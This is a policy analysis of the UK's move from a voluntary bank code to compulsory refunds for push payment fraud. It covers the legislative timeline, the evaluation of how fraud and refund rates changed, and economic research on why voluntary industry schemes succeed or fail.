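| Date | Step | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | The regulator proposes compulsory refunds | – |
| November 2021 | A minister promises legislation | 9 |
| July 2022 | The government introduces the Bill | 8 |
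| June 2023 | The Bill becomes law | 11 |
| December 2023 | The regulator issues the final rules | 6 |
| October 2024 | The rules take effect | 10 |

Parliament could not readily have removed the obstacle to compulsory refunds until the UK's transition out of EU law ended on 31 December 2020. The government then chose to put the change in a large financial services bill and introduce it "when Parliamentary time allows", so refunds had to wait for the rest of the bill. In its *10 key points from the PSR consultation* (2022), the law firm TLT expected the regulator to make its requirements in the second quarter of 2023 if the Bill came into force that spring. The Bill did not become law until the end of June.

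Section 72 then limited how long the regulator could take to impose a requirement, but set no deadline for the first refund. The regulator first proposed to start on 2 April 2024, then moved the date to October to give firms longer to prepare. If ministers had used a short, separate bill in 2021, the same decision might have taken effect a year or two sooner.

### The industry's objections and the late cut in the cap

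Between 2021 and 2023, payment firms objected to compulsory refunds. They repeated their old warning that customers would take less care, and added that some customers would invent frauds. Some firms thought the scheme should not cover small purchases that went wrong, and many wanted social media and telecoms companies, where many frauds begin, to share the cost. The regulator agreed that those companies should do more, but it had no power over them.

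Smaller firms had the most to lose, because those outside the Code had usually paid nothing when they held a fraudster's account and would now owe half of each refund. The Electronic Money Association (EMA, 2022) warned the regulator that its proposals might have a significant effect, and another trade body, the Payments Association (2022), also doubted that compulsory refunds were the right answer.

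In CP22/4 the regulator treated the policy as a means of getting firms to improve their controls, because a firm with many fraudsters among its customers would face high costs. But it conceded that these costs could, in principle, threaten the finances of some small firms, and said it was discussing the risk with the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks.

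The same concern arose in the argument over the maximum refund. PS23/4 set it at £415,000 per claim, then the Financial Ombudsman Service's award limit for most complaints. On 4 September 2024, less than five weeks before the rules were due to start, the regulator proposed cutting it to £85,000, then the limit on compensation for a customer's deposits in a failed bank. It allowed two weeks for comments and confirmed the new figure later that month.

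The regulator justified the lower cap by saying that it would still cover more than 99% of claims and that firms had raised concerns about how very large claims would affect smaller businesses. The Payments Association had lobbied for an even lower limit, while Which? opposed the cut.

Because the two firms split each refund equally, the firm that held the fraudster's account would have owed £207,500 on a £415,000 claim, and would owe £42,500 on an £85,000 claim. A large bank could absorb either sum, but a start-up might not survive several of the larger claims.

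This was a reasonable but not a new ground for a lower cap. The regulator had recognised the risk in 2022, and when it chose £415,000 everyone involved already knew that very large frauds were rare. The difference by September 2024 was that the start date was close and firms were pressing harder. The published reasons may therefore better explain why the regulator thought £85,000 defensible than why it reopened the question. Anyone who lost more could still complain to the ombudsman about a bank's conduct, and the ombudsman's own limit did not fall.

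## What changed under the compulsory rules

The compulsory rules replaced the Code on 7 October 2024. Banks could no longer refuse a refund on the grounds that the customer should have checked more carefully, and the firm that held the fraudster's account owed half of each refund. Over the following year firms refunded a larger share of the money their customers lost, and domestic push payment fraud fell. It is uncertain how much of that fall came from the rules, and by 2026 reported losses were rising again.

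### What firms must now do

The rules apply to almost every firm whose UK accounts can send or receive Faster Payments, including small firms that reach the system through a larger bank. Credit unions are among the few exceptions. The Bank of England introduced similar rules at the same time for CHAPS, the payment system it operates. The protected payers are much the same as under the Code.

When a customer reports a fraud, the sending firm has two hours to notify the receiving firm and five business days to pay the refund. It can "stop the clock" while it waits for information, as Frontier Economics explains, but it must close the claim by the 35th business day. Under the Code, a receiving firm owed money only if it had fallen short of a standard, and in practice it rarely paid. Now it must repay the sending firm half of the refund even if it did everything properly, so the two firms have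 no reason to argue about fault.

A firm can refuse a refund if the customer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023). Gross negligence counts only if it led the customer to breach the standard of caution, which has four requirements:

- Take notice of specific warnings from the bank, or from a body such as the police, that the payment is likely to be a scam.
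- Report the fraud promptly, and within 13 months of the last fraudulent payment.
- Answer the bank's reasonable requests for information.
- Let the bank report the fraud to the police, or report it directly if asked.

Only the first requirement concerns what the customer did before paying. The Code's broad test, whether the customer had a reasonable basis for belief, no longer applies. The Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023) puts the burden of proof on the sending firm. The law firm Allen & Overy noted that the customer must have shown a "significant degree of carelessness", which is harder to prove than ordinary negligence. A firm cannot use the standard against a customer whose vulnerability made the fraud materially harder to resist.

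The sending firm may deduct an excess of up to £100 per claim, except from vulnerable customers, and need not refund more than £85,000. The regulator lowered this cap from £415,000 shortly before the rules took effect.

The rules also exclude disputes with genuine sellers, payments abroad, payments for unlawful purposes, transfers to an account that the customer controls, and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. If a fraudster persuades a customer to move money to the customer's own account at a second firm and then on to the fraudster, the rules cover only the second transfer. Which? (2026) pointed out that transfers between two accounts at the same bank are not covered either, because they do not pass through Faster Payments.

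### The £10,000 claim again

If the homeowner reported the fake builder under these rules, the bank's fraud team would need to know whether the builder was a fraudster and whether the homeowner had recklessly ignored a specific warning from the bank. A general message about scams, shown before every payment, would probably not count as a specific warning. The team would not need to ask about written quotes, online reviews or whether the price was too low.

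The table assumes that both banks had met the Code's standards and that the homeowner's bank now deducts the full £100 excess.

| The facts | Refund under the Code | Refund under the compulsory rules |
|---|---|---|
| The homeowner had a reasonable basis for belief | £10,000 | £9,900 |
| The homeowner had no reasonable basis for belief but was not grossly negligent | Nothing, unless the bank chose to pay | £9,900 |
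| The homeowner was grossly negligent in ignoring a specific warning | Nothing, unless the bank chose to pay | Nothing, unless the bank chooses to pay |
| The homeowner ignored the same warning because of a vulnerability | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| The homeowner's bank had never signed the Code | No right to a refund | £9,900 |
| The builder was genuine but did the work badly | Nothing | Nothing |
| The builder's account was abroad | Nothing | Nothing |

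Careless homeowners and people whose banks had not signed the Code gain most from the compulsory rules. A careful customer of a signatory can be £100 worse off. The homeowner's bank and the builder's bank each pay £4,950 of a £9,900 refund, even if the builder's bank had never signed the Code and would probably have paid nothing before.

This claim is hardest to decide if the builder does half the work and disappears. The compulsory rules removed most judgements about the customer, but the bank must still decide whether the builder was a fraudster or merely bad at his job, and the homeowner's £9,900 depends on that decision.

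### How Frontier Economics measured the effect

The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate compulsory refunds, along with the regulator's separate policy of publishing each bank's fraud figures. The consultancy worked from September 2025 to June 2026 and published its results on 1 July 2026. It had data from 23 firms that handled 95% of Faster Payments and were required to supply it. It also received 15 replies to a voluntary survey and held 25 interviews, mostly with payment firms but also with consumer groups, trade bodies and companies selling fraud-detection tools.

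The evaluation compares fraud from April to December 2023, before the rules, with fraud from October 2024 to September 2025, after them. Frontier left out the months between because the regulator had published the final rules in December 2023, so firms may already have been preparing. It also adjusted for the season, since losses peak every summer.

Frontier dated each scam by the day the victim paid, while UK Finance uses the day the bank closes the claim, which can be much later. Dating by payment makes sense for testing a rule that began on a particular day, but it can undercount recent scams. When Frontier collected its data in December 2025, many people who had paid a fraudster that summer did not yet know they had been scammed. Counting every reported scam would have made recent months look better than they were, so Frontier counted only scams that victims reported within six months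 of paying, in both periods.

This cut-off works well for the homeowner, who knows within a week that no builder is coming, but badly for victims of fake investments, which may pay small "returns" for months before anyone suspects fraud. Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, found an average delay of about 18 months across 594 investment cases. In the "before" period, the six-month rule captured 80% of the value victims eventually reported, and Frontier could draw no conclusion about the slower frauds.

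There was also no control group, because the rules bound the whole market on the same day. Two other changes happened at about the same time. Confirmation of Payee, the name check, became compulsory for more firms in October 2023 and October 2024. Frontier thought this extension explained little, because the largest banks, with about 90% of transactions, had introduced the check from 2020. From 30 October 2024, a new law gave firms more time to hold a payment they suspected was fraudulent. That change is harder to separate from the refund rules, since it began about three weeks after them and also helped firms stop fraud.

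### Less fraud, especially at the worst firms

The value of scams sent over Faster Payments was about 21% lower after the rules began, a fall of £73 million a year. Fraud also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, so the drop was not simply due to people sending less money. The number of fraudulent payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, though it rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of small purchase and advance-fee scams.

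The differences between firms are better evidence of what caused the fall than the total is. Before the rules, the firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud received 25 to 40 times as much, relative to their payments, as those with the lowest. The firms with the highest rates therefore had the most to lose from paying half of every refund. The five with the highest rates cut them by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23%, and some made none.

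Outgoing fraud followed a similar pattern. The five firms whose customers had lost the most relative to what they sent cut their loss rates by 43% to 88%. At the five firms with the lowest rates, the changes ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

Some of this would probably have happened without the rules. A firm with one of the worst rates over nine months may have had an unusually bad spell, and its rate would then tend to fall anyway. Rates at the firms with the lowest figures would tend to rise for the same reason. But chance alone is unlikely to explain why all five of the worst receiving firms at least halved their rates.

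The interviews also support the regulator's theory. One firm outside the Code told Frontier that the new liability had led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and called the rules "the main driver behind the investment". It built new detection models, began holding risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast. A signatory said the rules had sped up some improvements but had not "fundamentally led us down a different path". This difference fits a financial motive, because signatories were already refunding many of their own customers. Payment firms had opposed the rules, so they had little reason to exaggerate the benefits. However, firms outside the Code often started with weaker controls, and some of their spending may have been overdue anyway.

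Firms made less progress in recovering money once it had reached a fraudster. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims. Some people told Frontier that larger firms were unwilling to spend time on low-value claims that smaller receiving firms wanted to investigate before paying their half. Firms still struggled to share data in real time, partly because sharing is of little use until most firms take part, and attempts to make it compulsory had stalled.

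### Publishing the figures did little by itself

In October 2023, the regulator began publishing reports that named each bank. It had hoped the reports would also put pressure on firms. In theory, customers would choose safer banks and embarrassed firms would improve.

Frontier found that the figures had little direct effect. Most of the people it interviewed did not mention them until prompted. Firms mainly used the figures to compare themselves with competitors and to support internal funding requests. Current account switching data did not clearly show that banks with poor results lost more customers afterwards. A few smaller firms said, though, that a bad result could attract attention from regulators or the press, and Which? reported that its articles on the rankings drew far more readers than similar pieces.

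This result is useful to anyone relying on disclosure to change companies' behaviour, as some AI laws do, but the test had weaknesses. The first figures came out two months before the regulator finalised the refund rules, so firms already preparing to refund fraud victims may not have noticed any extra pressure from publicity. Managers may also be reluctant to admit that a league table embarrassed them. The evidence on customers is stronger, because the switching data do not depend on what firms chose to tell an interviewer.

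### Why 88% and 65% are both correct

Between 7 October 2024 and 31 March 2026, firms refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims they had accepted as refundable, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's dashboard (2026). Frontier found that firms refunded 65% of the money lost to all confirmed push payment fraud in its data for January to September 2025, up from 54% before the rules. Frontier's data includes much fraud that the rules do not cover.

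Suppose a bank's customers lose £100,000. The bank decides that £26,000 is outside the rules, perhaps because customers sent it to cryptocurrency exchanges, and refunds none of it. It accepts claims for the other £74,000 but refunds only £65,000, because it deducts the £100 excesses, leaves out amounts over the cap and rejects some individual payments within those claims. The regulator would divide £65,000 by £74,000 and report 88%, while Frontier would divide it by £100,000 and report 65%.

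Frontier found an improvement of 11 percentage points, and its figures are the better guide to what the rules changed because it measured the periods before and after in the same way. The Payment Systems Regulator's dashboard compares its 88% with the 61% in UK Finance's data for personal accounts in 2024. That suggests a rise of 27 points, although the regulator cautions in the dashboard's notes that the two figures are not directly comparable. When it welcomed Frontier's evaluation, the regulator also said that firms were refunding 97% of in-scope claims. That seems to be a share of the number of claims rather than their value, since firms refused about 3% of claims for lack of caution.

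The 88% figure also doesn't account for wrongful refusals, because the calculation excludes any fraud that a bank wrongly records as a dispute with a seller. Frontier's rate might also leave out these losses, because it covers only confirmed fraud.

Customers reported about 438,300 claims over the 18 months. Firms accepted around 301,500 as refundable and refused the other 136,800 or so, or 31%. Judging by the 3% rate, only around 13,000 of these were refused for lack of caution. Firms refused the rest for other reasons, such as that the case was a dispute with a seller. Many of these refusals may have been right, but the regulator has data only from sending firms and cannot check it against figures from receiving firms.

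### The discretion that remained

After the rules took effect, signatories to the Code refunded 48% to 94% of confirmed losses, while other firms refunded 21% to 45%. Frontier counted TSB as a signatory because of TSB's refund guarantee. Several medium-sized and large firms outside the Code had raised their refund rates by 17 to 27 percentage points, and one small firm by about 45.

These rates need some care. Most firms' figures include payments that the rules exclude, so a bank whose customers often lose money through cryptocurrency will look mean even if it refunds every eligible claim. Some firms also had trouble reporting their data, and Frontier dropped those with known errors. But firms also made different decisions on the matters that the rules left to them:

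| Decision left to the firm | How much firms differed |
|---|---|
| Refusing a claim for lack of caution | One firm refused over 25% of claims, by number and by value; others refused none |
| Treating the customer as vulnerable | From 2% to 38% of claims |
| Deducting the excess of up to £100 | 93% of cases at firms outside the Code, 53% at signatories |
| Refunding losses above £85,000 | From almost all to none; signatories refunded 37% on average |

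The first row is the most worrying. Across the market, firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value for gross negligence. A firm that refuses a quarter of its claims on this ground either has unusually careless customers or interprets "gross negligence" much more loosely than other firms do. This resembles the old problem with the Code's test of the customer's conduct, but is much more limited. Complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service show a similar pattern. They equalled 1% to 2% of claims at most firms, but 4% to 13% at four firms outside the Code.

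The regulator admitted that firms were applying the policy inconsistently and promised to consult on changes before the end of 2026. It has stronger tools than the Lending Standards Board had, because firms now have a legal duty to refund and must send data on every claim. But it can't use those tools to make firms treat excesses and very large losses consistently, because the rules deliberately leave firms free to be generous there.

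### Did customers become careless?

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) records that many payment firms, when consulted on the rules in 2022, warned that customers would take less care, especially if firms could refuse refunds only for gross negligence. The regulator now takes the low rate of refusals for lack of caution as a sign that customers have not become less careful. In the first quarter of 2026, firms refused about 1,700 claims, or 2%, on this ground.

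A low refusal rate is weak evidence that customers are careful, because a firm must prove carelessness to refuse a claim. Firms told Frontier that the standard of caution was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. The rate could therefore be low because firms can seldom prove carelessness.

A January 2025 survey gives a better reason to doubt that carelessness explains much. Only 24% of consumers knew the policy existed, and only half of victims tried to get their money back. People can't rely on a guarantee they have never heard of. That may change as more people learn about the refunds, so the first year was a weak test of the industry's prediction.

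Firms had also feared that customers would invent claims. They rejected 0.5% of claims by value because they had established that the customer was lying, though a few firms suspected more lying than they could prove.

### Who gained and who paid

Firms' total refund bill hardly changed, because fraud fell while refund rates rose. Before the rules, firms refunded £54 of every £100 that customers lost, and customers bore the other £46. With 21% less fraud, customers would have lost £79 instead of £100. Firms would have refunded about £51 of that, leaving customers to bear about £28.

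Frontier estimated that customers gained £73 million a year, £39 million from higher refunds and £34 million from frauds that no longer happened and would not have been refunded. This is the same money as the £73 million fall in fraud, because firms paid out about as much as before and the whole saving went to customers.

Payment firms had other costs of £44 million to £56 million a year. They spent most of this, £31 million to £42 million, on detecting and preventing fraud, and the rest on handling claims, disputes and reporting. These figures are rough, scaled up from 17 firms that found it hard to separate the cost of the rules from what they would have spent anyway.

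The change in firms' annual refund bills ranged from a fall of £14 million to a rise of £18 million. For most firms with usable data, the bill fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue. Three had larger increases, one of them equal to 2.6% of revenue. Frontier found no clear evidence that the rules had driven firms out of the market or discouraged others from entering it, which had been the main worry about smaller firms. However, one year is a short time to see such effects.

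### Fraud that moved elsewhere

A criminal who finds UK accounts harder to use can ask the victim to send money abroad, or to buy cryptocurrency and transfer it. Neither payment qualifies for a refund. Most of the people Frontier consulted believed that fraudsters were changing tactics in this way.

Losses from personal accounts to international push payment fraud rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several fairly stable years. The timing is consistent with fraud moving to payments the rules don't cover, but the figures are dated by when firms closed the claims, so some of the frauds happened before the rules. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges grew by more, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, based on 13 firms that handled 56% of payments. But that growth began in the second quarter of 2023, well before the rules, and cryptocurrency fraud was spreading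 anyway.

Frontier could not tell how much of the £39 million rise in international losses the rules caused, so it calculated what would follow if they had caused all of it. It did not also subtract the cryptocurrency losses, because many of them were already included in the data behind the 21% fall.

| Estimated effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in fraud that victims reported within six months | +73 |
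| Firms' added costs | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit on these two items** | **17 to 29** |
| Fall in slower-to-surface fraud, if it matched the rest | +18 |
| Rise in international fraud, if the rules caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit on all four items** | **−4 to 8** |

The last figure depends on two assumptions that affect it in opposite ways. If slow frauds fell as much as quick ones, the rules broke even unless they caused at least £35 million of the £39 million rise abroad, which seems unlikely. If slow frauds did not fall at all, the rules could have failed to break even by causing £17 million of that rise, which is quite possible. The missing evidence on investment fraud therefore matters as much to the result as the evidence on displacement.

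Frontier concluded that the rules were probably worth their cost because, without them, fraud would have grown as more payments moved online and criminals began using AI. That is plausible but untested. The calculations also leave out victims' distress, which would strengthen the case for the rules, and the delays honest customers face when a bank holds their payment, which would weaken it.

### Losses rise again in 2026

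UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, disputed Frontier's findings on the day they were published. It said its own data showed a 19% rise in push payment fraud in 2025, and that counting scams by the date of payment would under-report romance and investment fraud. Frontier had already regrouped its data by the date of the claim, leaving out investment scams, and found that the two sources broadly agreed. Much of the rise in investment losses in 2025 probably came from payments made before the rules began.

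Both sides had an interest in the result. The regulator had commissioned a study of its own policy, and UK Finance wanted technology and telecoms companies to share the cost of fraud, which is easier to argue for if refunds by banks are not stopping it. But UK Finance's complaint was fair about the slow frauds, because Frontier had to guess at those.

The next figures are harder to explain by dating. Customers lost £316 million to push payment fraud in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, as Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reported from UK Finance's data. The number of cases rose by 25% to 138,345. (By coincidence, £316 million is also the amount that the regulator says firms refunded over 18 months. One is money stolen across the whole market in half a year, and the other is money returned under the compulsory rules.)

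Investment scams were again the largest category, at £126.3 million, up from £97.7 million in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%* (2025). Given the average delay of 18 months, many of these victims would have paid in 2024 or earlier, so the increase is weak evidence of the rules' effect. But losses to all other push payment fraud also rose, by nearly a fifth based on the figures in the two reports. About 69% of cases were purchase scams, and people who pay for goods that never arrive tend to notice quickly, so most of those payments must have happened long after the rules began.

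Some of this fraud will have been outside the rules, since UK Finance counts payments abroad and losses by large companies. Firms returned £205.7 million of the £316 million, or 65%. Frontier's rate is also 65%, but this is a coincidence because the two rates cover different losses.

Fraud covered by the rules may also be growing. Firms refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter since the rules began, even though the refund rate had barely moved. Part of the increase in refunds was inevitable, because the dashboard excludes payments made before 7 October 2024, and slow frauds from after that date are only now producing claims. Frontier's data stop in September 2025, so they cannot show whether the 21% fall lasted.

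## What research on other voluntary schemes found

The Code is a single case, but economists and management researchers have studied many other voluntary schemes, mostly promises by manufacturers to cut pollution. They have asked why companies volunteer to bear a cost, and whether those that volunteer then behave better than those that don't.

### Volunteering to avoid a law

A company may volunteer because it expects something worse if it does nothing. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements between regulators and polluters in which a background threat of legislation induces the polluters to take part. They returned to the subject in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). The core of the model is that a company accepts a voluntary cost if:

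voluntary cost < chance of a law × cost of the law

Suppose a compulsory refund law would cost a bank £10 million a year and a voluntary code £3 million. For simplicity, assume that keeping to the code rules out the law.

| Chance of a law if the bank does nothing | Most the bank would pay to avoid it | Does it accept the £3m code? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1m | No |
| 40% | £4m | Yes |
| 90% | £9m | Yes |

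The regulator faces a similar gamble. Suppose the whole £10 million would go to victims, but drafting and enforcing the law would cost the public £2 million. If the law has a 40% chance of passing, waiting for it is worth 40% of £8 million, or £3.2 million. Both sides would then do better with a code that costs the bank between £3.2 million and £4 million, all of it paid to victims, than by waiting. Victims would get less than half of what the law would have given them, even if the bank fully kept its promise. The regulator should reject the £3 million code in the table because it is worth slightly less than waiting.

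In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), the pressure on firms comes from consumers who might campaign for a law, rather than from a regulator. Campaigning takes money and effort, so firms can discourage it by improving things voluntarily. If a law would bring consumers £10 million and the campaign would cost them £3 million, firms that voluntarily give them £7 million leave them nothing to gain from campaigning. If the campaign would cost £6 million, £4 million is enough. On this reasoning, firms offer least where the people they harm find it hardest to organise.

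Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases as membership grew. Membership is an indirect measure, since the public concern that leads people to join could also change what customers and employees expect of a firm, but the result supports the main prediction.

Firms sometimes act voluntarily for reasons other than avoiding a law. TSB's refund guarantee, for example, gave the bank something to advertise. The model leaves out such motives, so it may be wrong about firms that compete on their reputation.

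### When some firms stay out

If several firms can avert a law together, each would prefer the others to do the work. Dawson and Segerson's *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2003) illustrates this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn a profit of $100. A firm that emits *e* units earns 100 − (10 − *e*)², so each further cut in emissions lowers its profit by more than the last.

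A regulator wants two firms' total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16. If the firms don't manage this voluntarily, it will impose a tax of $4 a unit. Under the tax, each firm would cut its emissions to 8 units, earn $96 and pay $32 in tax, leaving $64. If both firms join a voluntary scheme, they also emit 8 units each but keep the whole $96. If only one joins, it has to cut its emissions to 6 units and earns $84, while the other carries on as before.

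| | Firm B joins | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A joins** | A $96, B $96 | A $84, B $100 |
| **Firm A stays out** | A $100, B $84 | A $64, B $64 |

If firm B joins, firm A does better by staying out. If B stays out, A does better by joining, because it ends up with $84 instead of the $64 it would have after tax. So in the stable outcome, one firm makes all the cuts and the other makes none. The regulator still gets its 16 units, but the total cost is higher than under the tax because one firm has to make the expensive cuts. Dawson and Segerson found the same pattern in a more general model with many firms, where some join, the rest free-ride, and the scheme still meets its target.

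A tougher target makes the scheme more fragile. If the regulator wants 12 units, the lone volunteer has to cut its emissions to 2 units and earns $36. It would earn the same under the heavier tax this target requires, so it gains nothing by volunteering.

The result depends on each volunteer knowing that the scheme would fail without it, which may not hold in a larger group. Suppose ten banks follow the code at £3 million each, and one bank's departure would raise the chance of a law that costs each bank £10 million from zero to 5%. Leaving would save that bank £3 million and add an expected cost of only £0.5 million. Small firms are the most likely to reason this way, and Dawson and Segerson quote a 1997 European Environment Agency survey that found a high degree of free-riding among small and medium-sized firms.

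The Code had the same pattern of membership, with about ten large signatories and hundreds of payment firms outside. A polluter can make up for another firm's failure to cut emissions by cutting its own further, but more generous refunds from Nationwide do not help Monzo's customers. Free-riding was therefore more harmful in payments than in Dawson and Segerson's example, even though the signatories handled most of the money.

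### When the threat fades or becomes certain

In the first example, the bank accepted a code that cost £3 million because a 40% chance of a law made the code worth up to £4 million. If an election or a change of minister cuts that chance to 20%, the code is worth only £2 million, which is less than it costs. The bank can then leave, or stay and quietly do less. Staying is often the better choice for the bank, because leaving attracts attention and a loosely worded code leaves room to spend less.

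The threat of a law gives a firm reason to volunteer only to the extent that volunteering makes the law less likely. Suppose a law would cost a bank £10 million. If the law is certain to pass unless firms volunteer, the bank would pay up to £10 million to prevent it. If the bank can only lower the chance from 90% to 85%, it should pay no more than £0.5 million, and if the law will pass whatever firms do, volunteering is worth nothing.

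The Code's last months only partly fit this prediction. Metro Bank and the Co-operative Bank left once the compulsory rules were certain, as the model predicts, but they then refunded more. The model doesn't account for firms that prepare early for a law they cannot stop.

Some voluntary schemes have no real threat behind them. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers programmes in which a government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these programmes as a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. Lyon's model allows for another explanation, that governments use them as weak tools when political opposition has made a tax impossible. The same voluntary scheme could therefore exist because the threat is strong or because there is none. The Code began somewhere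 between the two, because the regulator could threaten legislation but had no power of its own to impose refunds.

### Whether members behaved better

In the 1980s, after the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, the public blamed the whole American chemical industry, and no company could repair the industry's reputation alone. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 its trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to accept. Members assessed their own progress each year. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

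King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using the emissions that plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and used the gap between predicted and actual emissions to measure how well the company managed its pollution. This was fairer than comparing raw totals, because members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

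The companies that joined polluted more than similar companies that did not. After joining, they improved no faster than the others, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record over time, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this second test was based on little data.

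Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same years, so a trade association could truthfully have claimed great progress since the programme began. But non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members improved at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to companies that had not joined. They also suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen", making good and bad companies look alike and taking pressure off the bad ones.

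The study measured only toxic emissions, while Responsible Care also covered worker safety, transport and emergency planning, where members may have done better. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier. The statistical models explained little of the variation between companies, partly because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. Still, ten years of compulsory reporting gave King and Lenox figures for both members and non-members from before the scheme began, which researchers on the Code never had.

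The industry responded in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had since replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme, with outsiders checking compliance. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal government report, the research had directly helped the programme achieve its promise. King has an obvious interest in that account, but both King and the industry supported outside checks. King thinks the more successful programmes have impartial checks on compliance, and campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

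*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), a second American study, examined what makes companies keep such promises. It followed industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and compared those that had committed to regulating themselves under different kinds of government pressure. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

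The finding about threats and the economic model can both hold because they concern different stages. A threat gives a company a reason to sign, but once the threat has passed, a company that signed only to avoid a penalty has little reason to keep complying unless somebody is checking. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement. For the Code, their results suggest that inspections probably did more to change banks' conduct than warnings about legislation did, though the banks' refund decisions improved slowly even under inspection.

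### A review of 161 schemes

After the government made regulation a last resort in 2010, the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity, compared a much wider range of voluntary schemes. Its report, *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), scored 161 schemes, over a quarter of them British, on whether they met their targets, how ambitious the targets were, and how many firms took part. Each score was 0, 0.5 or 1.

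The RSPB combined the scores both by averaging them and by multiplying them. If a scheme has ambitious targets that its members always meet, but hardly any members, its average is 0.67 and its product is zero. The product is the better guide to what a scheme achieves, because a serious failure on one measure can cancel success on the others.

| Measure | Schemes with a low score, as a share of those assessed on it |
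|---|---|
| Meeting targets | 64% |
| Ambition of targets | 78% |
| Participation | 57% |

Eighty-two percent of the schemes scored low on at least one measure. Those that ran alongside other policies, or under a credible threat of regulation, did better, but 66% of them still scored low on at least one measure, compared with 92% of the rest.

These figures are useful but rough. Fewer than a fifth of the schemes had enough published information for all three scores, and a scheme assessed on one measure has fewer chances to fail than one assessed on three. The "rest" also included schemes for which the RSPB had no information about other policies. For most schemes, nobody could say what would have happened without them. The RSPB campaigns for environmental law, which is a reason to read its conclusions carefully, but its scoring rules were explicit and three academics reviewed a draft.

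### Schemes that worked, and the ones nobody counts

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a scheme run by American nuclear operators, has a much better reputation. The operators set it up after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and it inspects their power stations. In a 1994 book, Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox noted that it had fewer members than Responsible Care, and that they competed less with each other because of government regulation. The institute also had a statutory regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It had twice given the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

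Nuclear operators were extensively regulated throughout, so the institute is evidence that a voluntary scheme can add to the law, but poor evidence that such a scheme can replace it. For most of the Code's existence, the Lending Standards Board had no comparable regulator backing it.

Voluntary rules have also worked with little help from the state, especially in shared fisheries and forests. King and Lenox attribute the difference to who suffers when members cheat. Overfishing hurts the fishing community itself, whereas a chemical company suffers from its pollution only if the public notices and blames the industry. The industry's association can therefore protect its members by improving their image instead of their conduct. Banks under the Code were closer to the chemical companies, because when a bank wrongly refused a refund, the customer bore the loss.

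These successes are easy to miss if one looks only at schemes that ended in legislation. Suppose governments threaten 100 industries with a law. In 60, firms improve enough for ministers to drop the idea, and in the other 40 they don't, so a law follows. A researcher who studies only those 40 will find that voluntary action failed every time. The economic model implies that a threat works best where no law ever appears, so the study would leave out the most successful threats.

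A scheme's survival doesn't show that it succeeded either. Responsible Care survived the 1990s, but its members improved no faster than other companies. Some schemes last because they work, but others last because the public has lost interest or the industry has enough support in Parliament. A fair comparison needs a measure of conduct, such as plant emissions or refund rates, that does not depend on whether a law followed. Judged by refund rates, the Code was a partial success, even though a law replaced it.

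The RSPB's sample avoids the worst of this bias because it included schemes regardless of how they turned out. It still missed any scheme without a public evaluation.

### Fraud codes outside the UK

Australia also moved from voluntary promises to law. Its banks announced the Scam-Safe Accord in November 2023. They promised a system for checking payees' names, stronger identity checks on new accounts, and more warnings and delays for suspicious payments, but did not promise refunds. Within days the government opened a consultation on compulsory codes. In February 2025 Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework, which requires banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms to prevent and respond to scams once ministers have designated each sector. Firms that break these rules can face fines of around A$50 million.

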